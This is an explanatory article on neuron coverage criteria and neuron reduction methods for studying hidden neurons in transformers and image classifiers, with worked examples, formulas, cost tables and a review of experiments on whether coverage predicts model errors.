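# Neuron coverage and neuron reduction as tools for interpreting hidden neurons in language models

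## Hidden neurons, coverage and reduction

Neuron coverage and neuron reduction are two ways of studying a neural network's hidden neurons, the units between its input and its output. Neuron coverage is the share of hidden neurons that a set of inputs activates. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program their tests run. Neuron reduction is the search for the smallest group of hidden neurons that can still do a given job, such as telling nouns from verbs or keeping the network's answer the same. It comes mostly from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look for these small groups because they suspect that large networks have many more neurons than any one task needs.

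### From a token to an activation

A language model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers fixed in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, each block has an attention part and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose those of the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The MLP then works on each token's vector separately.

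In the narrow sense of the word, hidden neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its computation, without bias terms, as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where x is the token's vector after attention. Multiplying x by the matrix W_in gives a new list of numbers, one per neuron. The function g then acts on each number by itself; one common choice, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. The results are the MLP activations. W_out converts them back to a vector of the original length, which the block adds to x before the next block takes over.

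The MLP's output can also be written as a sum of the rows of W_out, one per neuron, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The more active a neuron is on a token, the larger the multiple of its fixed row it adds to the output, and a neuron at zero adds nothing. Models such as Llama use a gated MLP, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry before applying W_out. The resulting activations can be negative, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean a weak effect.

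In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 hidden neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, or 14,336 per layer.

### What different studies count as a neuron

Other researchers define "neuron" differently. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, define it as one dimension of a layer's output vector. Google's BERT-base, an early transformer, has 13 such layers, including the embedding layer, with 768 dimensions each, and so 9,984 neurons. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use a broader definition that includes a single output dimension of any component, so each attention head in BERT-base contributes another 64 neurons. They add that the literature also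 calls neurons features, experts and units. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, count MLP activations, MLP outputs, and attention outputs both before and after the final projection. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come straight out of an elementwise nonlinearity and call everything else a unit or a dimension.

All of these involve a unit inside the model whose activation is a single number for each token. Their other differences matter for a mathematical reason. Suppose a network multiplies x by one matrix and then by another, with no g in between. We can rotate the intermediate vector in any direction and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix. This changes the intermediate coordinates but not the function the network computes, so no single coordinate is special. An elementwise g removes this freedom, because rotating before g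 and rotating after it give different results. Researchers call the coordinates after g a privileged basis. Single neurons in such a basis are more likely to mean something on their own, but they may not. For example, superposition, the spreading of many features over shared neurons, can prevent it.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is", and looked for small sets of units that preserve this preference. The sets they found among MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those among MLP outputs, even though both kinds of unit belong to the same MLPs. The number of neurons a model seems to need for verb agreement can therefore depend heavily on which units are counted as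 neurons. Arora and colleagues favour the hypothesis that the privileged basis explains the difference.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as a measure for testing networks that steer cars, classify images or detect malware. Ordinary software has code coverage, the share of the code that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the program carries out much the same matrix multiplications whatever the input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, a single random input reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

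Write N for the set of neurons, T for the set of inputs, a_n(x) for the activation of neuron n on input x, and t for a threshold that the tester picks. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_t(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \max_{x \in T} a_n(x) > t\,\}\right|}{|N|}$$

A neuron counts as covered if it passes the threshold at least once. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* uses the symbol for "for all inputs", which would require every input to activate the neuron. That must be a mistake, because the paper's written definition and algorithm both count a neuron after one activation, and *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing neural networks, uses the words "at least one test case". For text, x can stand for one token in its context.

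Because the formula uses a maximum, adding inputs can raise coverage but never lower it, and raising the threshold can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged. Ren and colleagues generalise the formula to count groups of neurons as well as single ones, and to allow other rules for when a neuron or group counts. Each combination of what is counted and the rule for counting it is a coverage criterion.

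Prompt coverage is a different measure from neuron coverage, despite the similar name. It is the share of prompts for which at least one of the neuron groups a researcher has already found explains part of the model's prediction. Shilov and colleagues report 10.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, using groups of at most 128 neurons. The neuron coverage of the same prompts could still be close to 100%, because 10.3% is a share of prompts, not the share of neurons that were active.

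### Neuron reduction

"Neuron reduction" is not a set term in the literature. It serves here as an umbrella for removing redundant neurons, searching for minimal neuron sets and pruning neurons by ablation. What these have in common is a search for

$$S^{*} \in \underset{S \subseteq N}{\arg\min}\ |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(S) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,P(N)$$

where P(S) is the performance on some task with only the neurons in S, and ε is the tolerated loss. Dalvi and colleagues, for instance, ask for at least 97% of the performance that all neurons together allow, so their ε is 0.03. The formula leaves open what P measures. It may be the accuracy of a separate classifier that receives the activations in S, or it may be how well the model itself behaves when the neurons outside S are out of action, and a set that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

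Nobody can find the smallest set of neurons exactly for a real model. A network with n neurons has 2^n subsets, and Sajjad and colleagues point out that testing every combination by ablation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore rank the neurons and keep the top ones, or discard neurons step by step. This gives the smallest set their method found, but a smaller one may exist, and there may be several of the same size. Dalvi and colleagues choose one set and treat all remaining neurons as "redundant or irrelevant". This groups redundant neurons, which carry information that some kept neuron also carries, with irrelevant ones, which carry nothing useful for the task.

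Model compression is related, but its aim is to make a network smaller or faster. An engineer who compresses a network need not care which units were removed or why the result still works. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the original without identifying which of the original's neurons mattered. Dalvi and colleagues similarly criticize earlier work for removing attention heads and layers without first measuring how much redundancy each part of the network had.

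Their own study does end with a speed-up. Keeping fewer neurons cut the running time of a small classifier on top of BERT from 50 seconds to 10. BERT itself ran faster only when they could also leave out its upper layers, because computing even ten neurons in a late layer requires running all the layers below it.

### Probes, attribution and ablation

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If it is accurate on examples held back from training, the activations carry information about the property. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation, and that the model may not use the information when it predicts the next token.

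Ablation tests directly whether the model uses a neuron. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation while the model runs and observes how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's mean over many inputs, or its value on some other input, and the choice can affect the result. If the neuron's activation is rarely zero, setting it to zero gives the rest of the network an input unlike any it received in training, and part of the damage comes from that unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the neuron.

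Running the model once per neuron is slow, so many studies begin with attribution, a score that estimates how much each neuron contributed to one prediction. Shilov and colleagues multiply each neuron's activation by its gradient (the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted token changes with that activation) and take the absolute value. To a first approximation, this is how much the log-probability would change if the neuron were set to zero. One backward pass gives the scores for all neurons, but they can be misleading where the network's response is far from linear.

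Measuring the change in a prediction takes a little care too, because a prediction is a whole list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. A usual measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the original distribution p and the changed one q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{w} p(w) \log \frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same. For example, if there are only two possible tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a shift to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a value of about 0.04, using natural logarithms. A shift to 0.5 and 0.5 gives about 0.37, and a complete swap gives about 1.76.

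A group of neurons is necessary for a prediction if ablating the group changes the prediction, and sufficient if the prediction stays much the same when the other neurons within a stated scope are ablated. Shilov and colleagues require a divergence of at least 0.7 for necessity and at most 0.2 for sufficiency. Their scope is the MLP neurons of chosen layers, except for a few that rank as influential on a large share of prompts. Those few neurons, attention and all the other layers keep running, so "sufficient" in such a study doesn't mean that the group could produce the prediction alone. If a layer hardly matters for a prompt, any group in it will look sufficient, even an empty one, so Shilov and colleagues also check that ablating the chosen layers, including the group, changes the prediction.

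### An example with four neurons

Take a made-up layer with four neurons and three inputs.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Input 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Highest value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the inputs cover neurons A, B and D, so coverage is 75%. At 0.85, B is no longer covered and coverage falls to 50%. Input 3 covers no additional neurons at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it is the only input that covers D.

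Suppose the task is to tell input 1 from input 2, and a neuron's activations on the two inputs must differ by at least 0.5 to tolerate slight noise. The difference is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so either neuron is sufficient alone, and the minimal sets are {A} and {B}. A method that returned {A} would discard B along with C, which never activates. D passes both coverage thresholds but is nearly useless for this task, because slight noise would erase the difference between its activations of 0.6 and 0.7. B fails the stricter coverage threshold even though it is sufficient for the task.

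Suppose also that the rest of the network subtracts B from A and answers "input 1" if the result is positive and "input 2" if it is negative. D is active but has an attribution of exactly zero, because the rule doesn't use it. Without ablation, the network gets 0.7 on input 1 and −0.7 on input 2, both correct. Setting A to zero gives −0.2 on input 1, and setting B to zero gives 0.1 on input 2. Both answers are wrong, so both A and B are necessary by zero ablation.

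Mean ablation leads to the opposite conclusion. The mean of A over the three inputs is 0.33, and replacing A with that value gives 0.13 and −0.47, which are still correct. Replacing B with its mean of 0.43 gives 0.47 and −0.33, which are also correct. The network fails to distinguish the two inputs only when both neurons are set to their means, which gives −0.1 for each input. Under mean ablation, either neuron is sufficient and neither is necessary on its own, but the network needs at least one of them.

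## How neuron coverage is calculated

Pei and colleagues modelled neuron coverage on code coverage. To show why coverage matters, they describe a program with a bug that appears only when the input is one particular number. Testers who pick numbers at random will probably never run the faulty line, but a code coverage report would show that they missed it. Their neural network example is an image classifier with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If the classifier mistakes a clown's face for a car, ordinary test photographs are unlikely to reveal the error, because few of them make both neurons highly active.

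However, neuron coverage might not reveal this gap, because it records which neurons have been active but not which have been active together. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car would together cover both neurons, even if no test showed a clown.

DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues built around the measure, searches for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagree. If two networks put an image in different classes, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The program starts from an input that all the networks put in the same class c, picks one network j at random, and changes the input step by step to raise

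$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability of class c according to network k, f_n(x) is the activation of a neuron that no earlier input has covered, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The first two terms favour an input that only network j moves out of class c. The last term favours an input that activates the new neuron. One error found in this way was in a self-driving network that steered left on one road image but right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it.

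In three runs on images of handwritten digits, the coverage term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points. It also moved the generated images 7% to 30% further from their starting images, measured pixel by pixel, and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues interpret the greater distance as greater diversity, but distance does not measure how many different errors the images expose.

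### Where the analogy breaks

A line of code has a fixed role and a test either runs it or doesn't, whereas a neuron's activation is a matter of degree. Activations of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same effect on the rest of the network, but with a threshold of 0.5, only the second counts toward coverage.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, add two objections. A neuron below the activation threshold can still influence the prediction, unlike a line of code that doesn't run, which has no effect on the result. The activations of neurons in the same layer also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it doubtful that each neuron should count as a separate unit. Pei and colleagues had justified counting neurons individually by arguing that each tends to extract its own feature, though they concede that a neuron can't always be matched to one object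 or property.

Later criteria differ mainly in how they address these problems. Some divide the activations more finely, others compare neurons within a layer, and a few drop thresholds.

### The main criteria on a small example

This example uses a made-up layer with three neurons, P, Q and R, and four test inputs. The first row gives each neuron's range of activations on the training data.

| | P | Q | R |
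|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | 0 to 8 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 8 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |

**Threshold coverage (NC).** The original criterion counts a neuron as covered if its highest activation passes the threshold. At a threshold of 4, the inputs cover P and Q but not R, so NC is 2/3, or 67%.

When a network's layers work on different scales, Pei and colleagues first rescale each layer's activations, separately for every input, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Activations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and activations of 20, 10 and 0 therefore both become 1, 0.5 and 0. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) criticizes this step because a rescaled value of 0.3 means something different on each input. It also objects to using a single threshold for all neurons, because a neuron whose activations are always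 small may never pass it, however thorough the tests. It instead judges each neuron against that neuron's own range of activations on the training data.

**Sections of the training range (KMNC).** K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and counts the sections that at least one input reaches:

$$\mathrm{KMNC} = \frac{\sum_{n \in N} |\{i : \exists x \in T,\ a_n(x) \in S_i^n\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

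where S_i^n is the i-th section of neuron n. With k = 4, the inputs reach all four of P's sections. They reach one of Q's, because 6 is outside its range, and two of R's. KMNC is therefore 7/12, or 58%.

**Values outside the range (NBC and SNAC).** Write U for the neurons that exceed their training maximum on at least one input, and L for those that fall below their training minimum. Neuron boundary coverage counts both kinds, while strong neuron activation coverage counts only the first:

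$$\mathrm{NBC} = \frac{|U| + |L|}{2|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC} = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

Only Q goes outside its range, above the maximum, so NBC is 1/6 (17%) and SNAC is 1/3 (33%). The training data score zero on both criteria by definition. A ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero, so if its training minimum is zero, no input can cover its lower region and NBC cannot reach 100%.

**Most active neurons (TKNC).** Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one input:

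$$\mathrm{TKNC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{x \in T} \bigcup_{i} \mathrm{top}_k(x, i)\right|}{|N|}$$

where top_k(x, i) is the set of the k most active neurons in layer i on input x. With k = 1, the top neuron is R on input 1, P on input 2, Q on input 3 and P again on input 4, so TKNC is 100%. R counts here even though it never passes the threshold of 4. Ma and colleagues also define top-k neuron patterns (TKNP), the number of different combinations of top neurons across all layers. The example has three.

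**Covariance within a layer (NLC).** Yuan and colleagues discard thresholds and sections. Their criterion, called neural coverage, measures how widely the activations in a layer vary and how closely they vary together. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. For a layer l with m_l neurons,

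$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i=1}^{m_l} \sum_{j=1}^{m_l} |\mathrm{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. In the example the variances are 5 for P, 4 for Q and 1 for R. P and Q have a covariance of 4, which enters the sum twice, and the other covariances are zero. The score is (5 + 4 + 1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 2.

If P and Q varied just as widely but independently, the score would be only 10/9, or about 1.1. NLC is therefore higher for inputs that make neurons vary together, even though independent variation would produce a wider variety of layer states.

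**Causal links between layers (CC).** Causal coverage treats the network as a graph whose edges are the connections between neurons in neighbouring layers. It is the share of those edges that a statistical procedure can recover from the test activations alone:

$$\mathrm{CC} = \frac{|E \cap \hat{E}|}{|E|}$$

where E is the set of real edges and Ê the set recovered. As Ren and colleagues describe the procedure, testing the edge from P to a neuron Y in the next layer begins by weakening the other inputs to Y according to how closely they vary with P. Each other input v_i is multiplied by 1 − α_i, where

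$$\alpha_i = \frac{|\mathrm{cov}(v_i, P)|}{\sum_j |\mathrm{cov}(v_j, P)|}$$

In the example, α is 4/4 = 1 for Q and 0 for R. The procedure therefore sets Q to zero, leaves R unchanged and recomputes Y. If a test shows that the new Y still depends on P, the edge counts as recovered. With two neurons in the next layer, there are six edges, so recovering three would give a CC of 50%.

The abbreviation CC can be confusing because Yuan and colleagues use it for an unrelated criterion, cluster-based coverage, which groups a layer's outputs by their distance from one another and counts the groups.

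The same four inputs score 17%, 33%, 58%, 67% or 100%, depending on the criterion, and NLC isn't a percentage. Saying that some tests reach "80% neuron coverage" means little without naming the criterion.

### Memory and computing costs

Ren and colleagues calculate how much computation each criterion adds to running the model. In the table below, m is the total number of neurons, n_i the number in layer i, s the number of test inputs, r the number of training inputs and k the number of sections. The entries show how the added computation grows, leaving out constant factors.

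| Criterion | Values to store | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| NC | m | s·m |
| KMNC | (2 + k)·m | s·k·m + r·m |
| NBC | 3·m | 2·s·m + r·m |
| SNAC | 3·m | s·m + r·m |
| TKNC | m | s·Σ n_i log n_i |
| NLC | Σ n_i² | s·m + s·Σ n_i(n_i + 1)/2 |
| CC | Σ n_i² over the chosen layers | as for NLC, plus terms for the edges and the independence tests |

NLC's memory use grows with the square of the number of neurons. For one MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, NC needs 14,336 yes-or-no marks, while NLC needs about 205 million covariances, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ren and colleagues calculated CC on only three layers.

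The main obstacle to calculating KMNC, NBC and SNAC is finding each neuron's range over the training data. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) ruled out all three because running the entire training data through a model would take too long. Storing the hidden states for just 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, took 5.2 terabytes. Keeping only a running minimum and maximum for each neuron would avoid that storage, but the model would still have to process all the training data. Zhou, Li and colleagues also excluded CC, whose running time was hundreds of times that of NC.

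Ren and colleagues could keep the three range-based criteria because they worked with models fine-tuned (trained further) for particular tasks. The training sets for their classification tasks contained between 25,000 and 550,000 texts. The resulting ranges describe the neurons only on those tasks, so a value outside the range may be ordinary for the model on other text.

### Adapting the criteria to transformers

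Most of these criteria come from work on image classifiers, in which a neuron can have one value per image. In a transformer, a neuron has one value per token, so researchers must decide how to handle its 50 values for a text of 50 tokens. They must also decide which units to count.

Ren and colleagues count several kinds of attention and MLP activations as neurons, but leave out queries, keys and values, the intermediate vectors that attention uses to combine information across tokens. They average each neuron's activations over all the tokens in a text, as earlier researchers averaged over the positions in an image.

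Averaging a neuron's activations across tokens gives one stable number per text, but it can hide a brief response. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token and 0 on the other nineteen. Its average is 0.25, so it would count as inactive under a threshold of 0.5, even though it responded strongly to one token. Positive and negative activations can also cancel out in the average.

Zhou and colleagues instead read the activations at the last token of the query. This token can draw on all earlier ones through attention, so its vector can summarize the whole query. A neuron that responds only to a particular word in the middle of the query may be inactive at the last token. Zhou and colleagues also report separate scores for attention outputs and MLP outputs, which can be quite different for the same queries.

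Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, keep every position separate. What they call a word-level neuron is one dimension of one layer's output vector at one position in the text. An attention-level neuron is the weight that one attention head gives to one pair of positions. For BERT with texts of up to 128 tokens, there are 128 × 128 × 12 × 12, or about 2.4 million, attention-level neurons. The number of word-level neurons is 128 × 768 × 13, or about 1.3 million. (The paper gives 0.1 million, which is the figure for a single layer.)

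As in KMNC, they divide each neuron's training range into sections, which they call bins. The basic score is

$$\mathrm{COVER} = \frac{A_w + \lambda A_a}{B_w + \lambda B_a}$$

where A_w and A_a are the numbers of word-level and attention-level bins that the tests reach, B_w and B_a are the total numbers of bins, and λ sets the weight of attention.

Many of these neurons have little to do with the task being tested. Mask Neuron Coverage, or MNCOVER, therefore restricts the count to important words and important word pairs. Sekhon and colleagues learn which ones are important before testing begins:

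1. They insert an extra layer between the model's word vectors and the rest of the model, whose weights stay fixed.
2. The extra layer has an adjustable probability of keeping each word in the vocabulary, and another for each pair of words. It mixes into each word's vector the vectors of the words paired with it, and then removes the words it doesn't keep.
3. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the model's predictions stay close to the original ones while few pairs remain. Two further terms discourage the probabilities from moving far from a random starting assumption.
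4. The result is two masks, lists of ones and zeros that mark each word and each pair as important or not.

MNCOVER counts a bin only if an important word or pair reaches it. Each token has 768 × 13 = 9,984 word-level neurons and reaches at most one bin for each. If a text has four tokens and the mask keeps two, the text can add at most 39,936 word-level bins to COVER but only 19,968 to MNCOVER. Both scores have the same denominator.

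Sekhon and colleagues use the score to shrink test sets by discarding any sentence that doesn't raise coverage. In their example, "We like this food" and "I liked this aircraft" are unnecessary after "I liked the cabin crew", which has the same structure. The procedure removed 64% of the tests on average. A coverage score alone doesn't show whether the remaining tests are better at finding errors.

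### How far the score depends on settings

Zhou and colleagues used a different neuron coverage threshold for each of the four language models they tested, because the models' activations differ so much in size. They chose the thresholds by trial. The table gives each model's coverage on the same 1,500 ordinary queries.

| Model | Threshold | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.1 | 37% | 53% |
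| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.25 | 51% | 77% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.75 | 53% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 50 | 30% | 52% |

The highest threshold is 500 times the lowest, so the table doesn't show that the queries tested Pythia more thoroughly than Gemma. A lower threshold for Gemma could have reversed the order. Coverage can still be compared within one model, and Zhou and colleagues say they are more interested in changes in coverage than in exact values.

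One threshold may not suit every layer of a model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhou and colleagues found that the average and spread of the neurons' highest activations grow from the early blocks to the late ones. A fixed threshold is therefore harder to pass in the early blocks, and low coverage there may only reflect smaller activations.

Ren and colleagues varied the threshold while keeping the model and texts the same. For Llama 2 on classification tasks, NC was 96.6% at a threshold of 0.25, 60.3% at 0.5 and 37.1% at 0.75. For BERT, it was 100%, 99.9% and 83.0%. BERT's score was already at its maximum at the lowest threshold, so more inputs could not raise it and NC could no longer distinguish one set of tests from another.

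Both groups tested a version of Llama 2 at a threshold of 0.25. Ren and colleagues measured coverage of 96.6%, while Zhou and colleagues measured 51% for attention outputs and 77% for MLP outputs. The groups used different texts (5,000 in one study and 1,500 in the other), counted different units and treated tokens differently. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap, but the published scores aren't enough to tell how much each one contributed.

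The criteria based on training ranges are just as sensitive to their settings. Ma and colleagues tested LeNet-1, a digit classifier with 52 neurons, on 10,000 images. KMNC was 64.5% with 1,000 sections per neuron and 37.3% with 10,000. For the slightly larger LeNet-4, SNAC fell from 13.5% to 1.4% when they raised each neuron's upper boundary by half a standard deviation.

NLC has no threshold to choose, which Yuan and colleagues consider an advantage. The score still depends on the size of a model's activations. Covariance multiplies pairs of activations, so doubling every activation quadruples the score. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, NLC ranged from about 2,400 for OPT's attention outputs to 333 billion for Gemma's MLP outputs, so scores from different models cannot be compared.

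### Why the number of inputs matters

Threshold coverage never falls as inputs are added, because it depends on each neuron's maximum value across the inputs. The same holds for KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC, because a section, region or neuron stays covered once any input covers it. Software testers call this property monotonicity.

NLC can fall when an input is added. In the three-neuron example, a fifth input with activations of 4, 4 and 2, the neurons' averages, would reduce the score from 2 to 1.6. More generally, a new activation lowers a neuron's variance if it lies within about one standard deviation of the mean.

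Yuan and colleagues deal with this by updating the score only when it rises. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that the score then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose one neuron has activations of 10 and −10 on two inputs and of 5 and −5 on two others. The variance is 100 if the larger pair comes first, because the smaller pair is then ignored, but it starts at 25 and rises only to 62.5 if the smaller pair comes first. In their experiments, reordering the tests reduced NLC by up to 10.42%. They also object that testers cannot use a score with no maximum to decide when to stop, although they accept that NLC could still guide a program that generates new tests.

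Monotonicity has a drawback of its own, which is that large sets of inputs score higher simply because they are large. Suppose a neuron passes the threshold on a share p of all inputs. The probability that n randomly chosen inputs cover it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

A neuron that is active on one input in a thousand has about a 10% chance of being active at least once in 100 inputs, 63% in 1,000 and 99% in 5,000, although its activation rate is the same in each case. For LeNet-5, a network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues measured 25.7% coverage on ten digit images and 83.6% on the full test set of 10,000.

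The number of test inputs can limit coverage when each neuron's range is divided into many sections. Ma and colleagues tested VGG-19, a large image classifier, on 5,000 photographs with 10,000 sections per neuron. If each photograph gives a neuron one value, 5,000 photographs can reach at most half of its sections, so KMNC could not exceed 50%. It was 13.5%. Adding 5,000 altered photographs that the network misclassified raised KMNC to between 18.5% and 19.1%, depending on the method of alteration. It also doubled the number of inputs, which raised the maximum possible KMNC to 100%. Without a comparison set containing 5,000 extra photographs that the network classifies correctly, the increase could be due to the errors, the alterations or the number of images.

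Replacing inputs is a fairer test than adding them. Zhou and colleagues did both with 500 paraphrases of queries already in their set of 1,500, such as "Name the capital city of France" for "What is the capital of France?". Adding the paraphrases raised NC in the attention outputs by 3.2% on average over the four models. When the paraphrases replaced 500 other queries, keeping the total at 1,500, NC fell by 4.0%.

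The number of top-neuron patterns depended even more on the size of the query set. In the attention outputs of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each of the 1,500 queries produced a different pattern. Adding 500 paraphrases increased the number of patterns by 33.0%, almost exactly the same as the increase in queries. Replacing 500 queries with paraphrases changed the number of patterns by only 0.3%, even though a third of the set then repeated other questions in the set.

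## Controlled tests of what a coverage score predicts

Testers have good reason to raise a coverage score if higher-scoring sets of inputs also expose more of a model's errors. Early evidence for this was hard to interpret. In the *DeepGauge* experiments, for example, coverage rose when misclassified photographs were added to a test set, but the set also doubled in size. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that programs that generate high-coverage inputs often search for misclassified inputs at the same time. They argue that this search probably explains the programs' success better than coverage does. In preliminary tests, they found adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong) throughout the small regions that coverage criteria define. A program that searches for such examples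 could therefore find them almost anywhere, whether or not its tests have high coverage.

Later experiments try to separate the effect of coverage from the number of inputs and the way of making them.

### Generating images to raise coverage

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, kept the size fixed. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for eight networks: four that read handwritten digits, two that classify small colour photographs and two that steer a car. To make the images, they used two standard algorithms that alter an image slightly so as to increase the network's error, and added a penalty:

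$$\lambda \sum_{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(a_l(x+\delta) \parallel U\big)$$

Here δ is the change to image x, a_l stands for the activations in layer l, and U is a uniform distribution. The penalty is lowest when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, so it tends to activate neurons that were quiet before. The weight λ ranged from 0, which switches the penalty off, to 100,000.

At a threshold of 0.2, altering the images raised coverage by an average of 17% relative to the originals. The method was less reliable at high thresholds. At 0.75, average coverage fell by 16% for one of the driving networks, possibly because the penalty lowers high activations as well as raising low ones.

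Harel-Canada and colleagues then correlated coverage with the share of images that the network got wrong. They did this for every combination of network, algorithm and threshold, 64 in all, and called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7. They also looked at how natural the images were and how evenly the network's predictions were spread over the classes. For naturalness they used two scores from research on image generation, both of which rely on a separate image classifier. For the spread of predictions they used Pielou's evenness, a measure from ecology:

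$$J = \frac{-\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c}{\ln C}$$

where p_c is the share of images that the network puts in class c, and C is the number of classes. It is 1 if every class receives the same number of images and 0 if one class receives them all.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations with coverage, out of 64 | Negative correlations, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images the network got wrong | 2 | 33 |
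| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Evenness of predictions | 3 | 21 |

Evenness suffered because images of some classes activate more neurons to begin with. Raising coverage pushed other images toward those classes.

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to generate good tests. But 58% of the correlations with errors are weak, between −0.3 and 0.3. Averaged over the networks, the correlations at thresholds above zero are all between −0.08 and 0.09, which looks more like no relationship than a harmful one. The correlations also vary a good deal between networks. ResNet56, one of the photograph classifiers, had correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 in five of its eight combinations, while one of the digit networks had −0.52 in two.

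The penalty also makes the search less effective at causing errors, because the algorithm has to even out the activations at the same time. The average share of images that the network got wrong fell from 65% without the penalty to 53% at a weight of 1 and 35% at the highest weight. The experiment is therefore good evidence against making coverage a goal when generating tests. It is weaker evidence about test sets that nobody has optimized, where those with higher coverage might still expose more errors. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result as a lack of correlation and do not claim that coverage is useless.

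Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated a 2020 experiment by Yan, Tao and colleagues. That experiment compared coverage-driven test generation with gradient-based generation, which uses the network's gradients to find the changes that most increase its error. The coverage-driven method found fewer defects and did less to make the network robust. Yang and colleagues added a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways to generate tests, and reached the same conclusion.

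One of their results is less discouraging for coverage. Retraining a network on gradient-based examples did not repair the errors that coverage-driven methods had found. Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was because coverage-driven methods can alter images in ways that gradient-based methods cannot. Yang and colleagues removed those alterations, but retraining still did not repair the errors. The two kinds of method therefore seem to find different errors, although the difference may come from how the programs search rather than from coverage itself.

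### Choosing which test sentences to keep

Sekhon and colleagues tested their coverage filter on sentences from CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020. CheckList generates large numbers of test sentences from templates, for instance by changing names, adding typos or negating a statement. Sekhon and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, on 23 kinds of CheckList test for sentiment, with an initial test set of 1,500. They tried ten thresholds for how much a sentence had to raise Mask Neuron Coverage to pass the filter.

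| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Tests removed | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| Change in failure rate at the best minimum | +13.78 points | +7.29 points |
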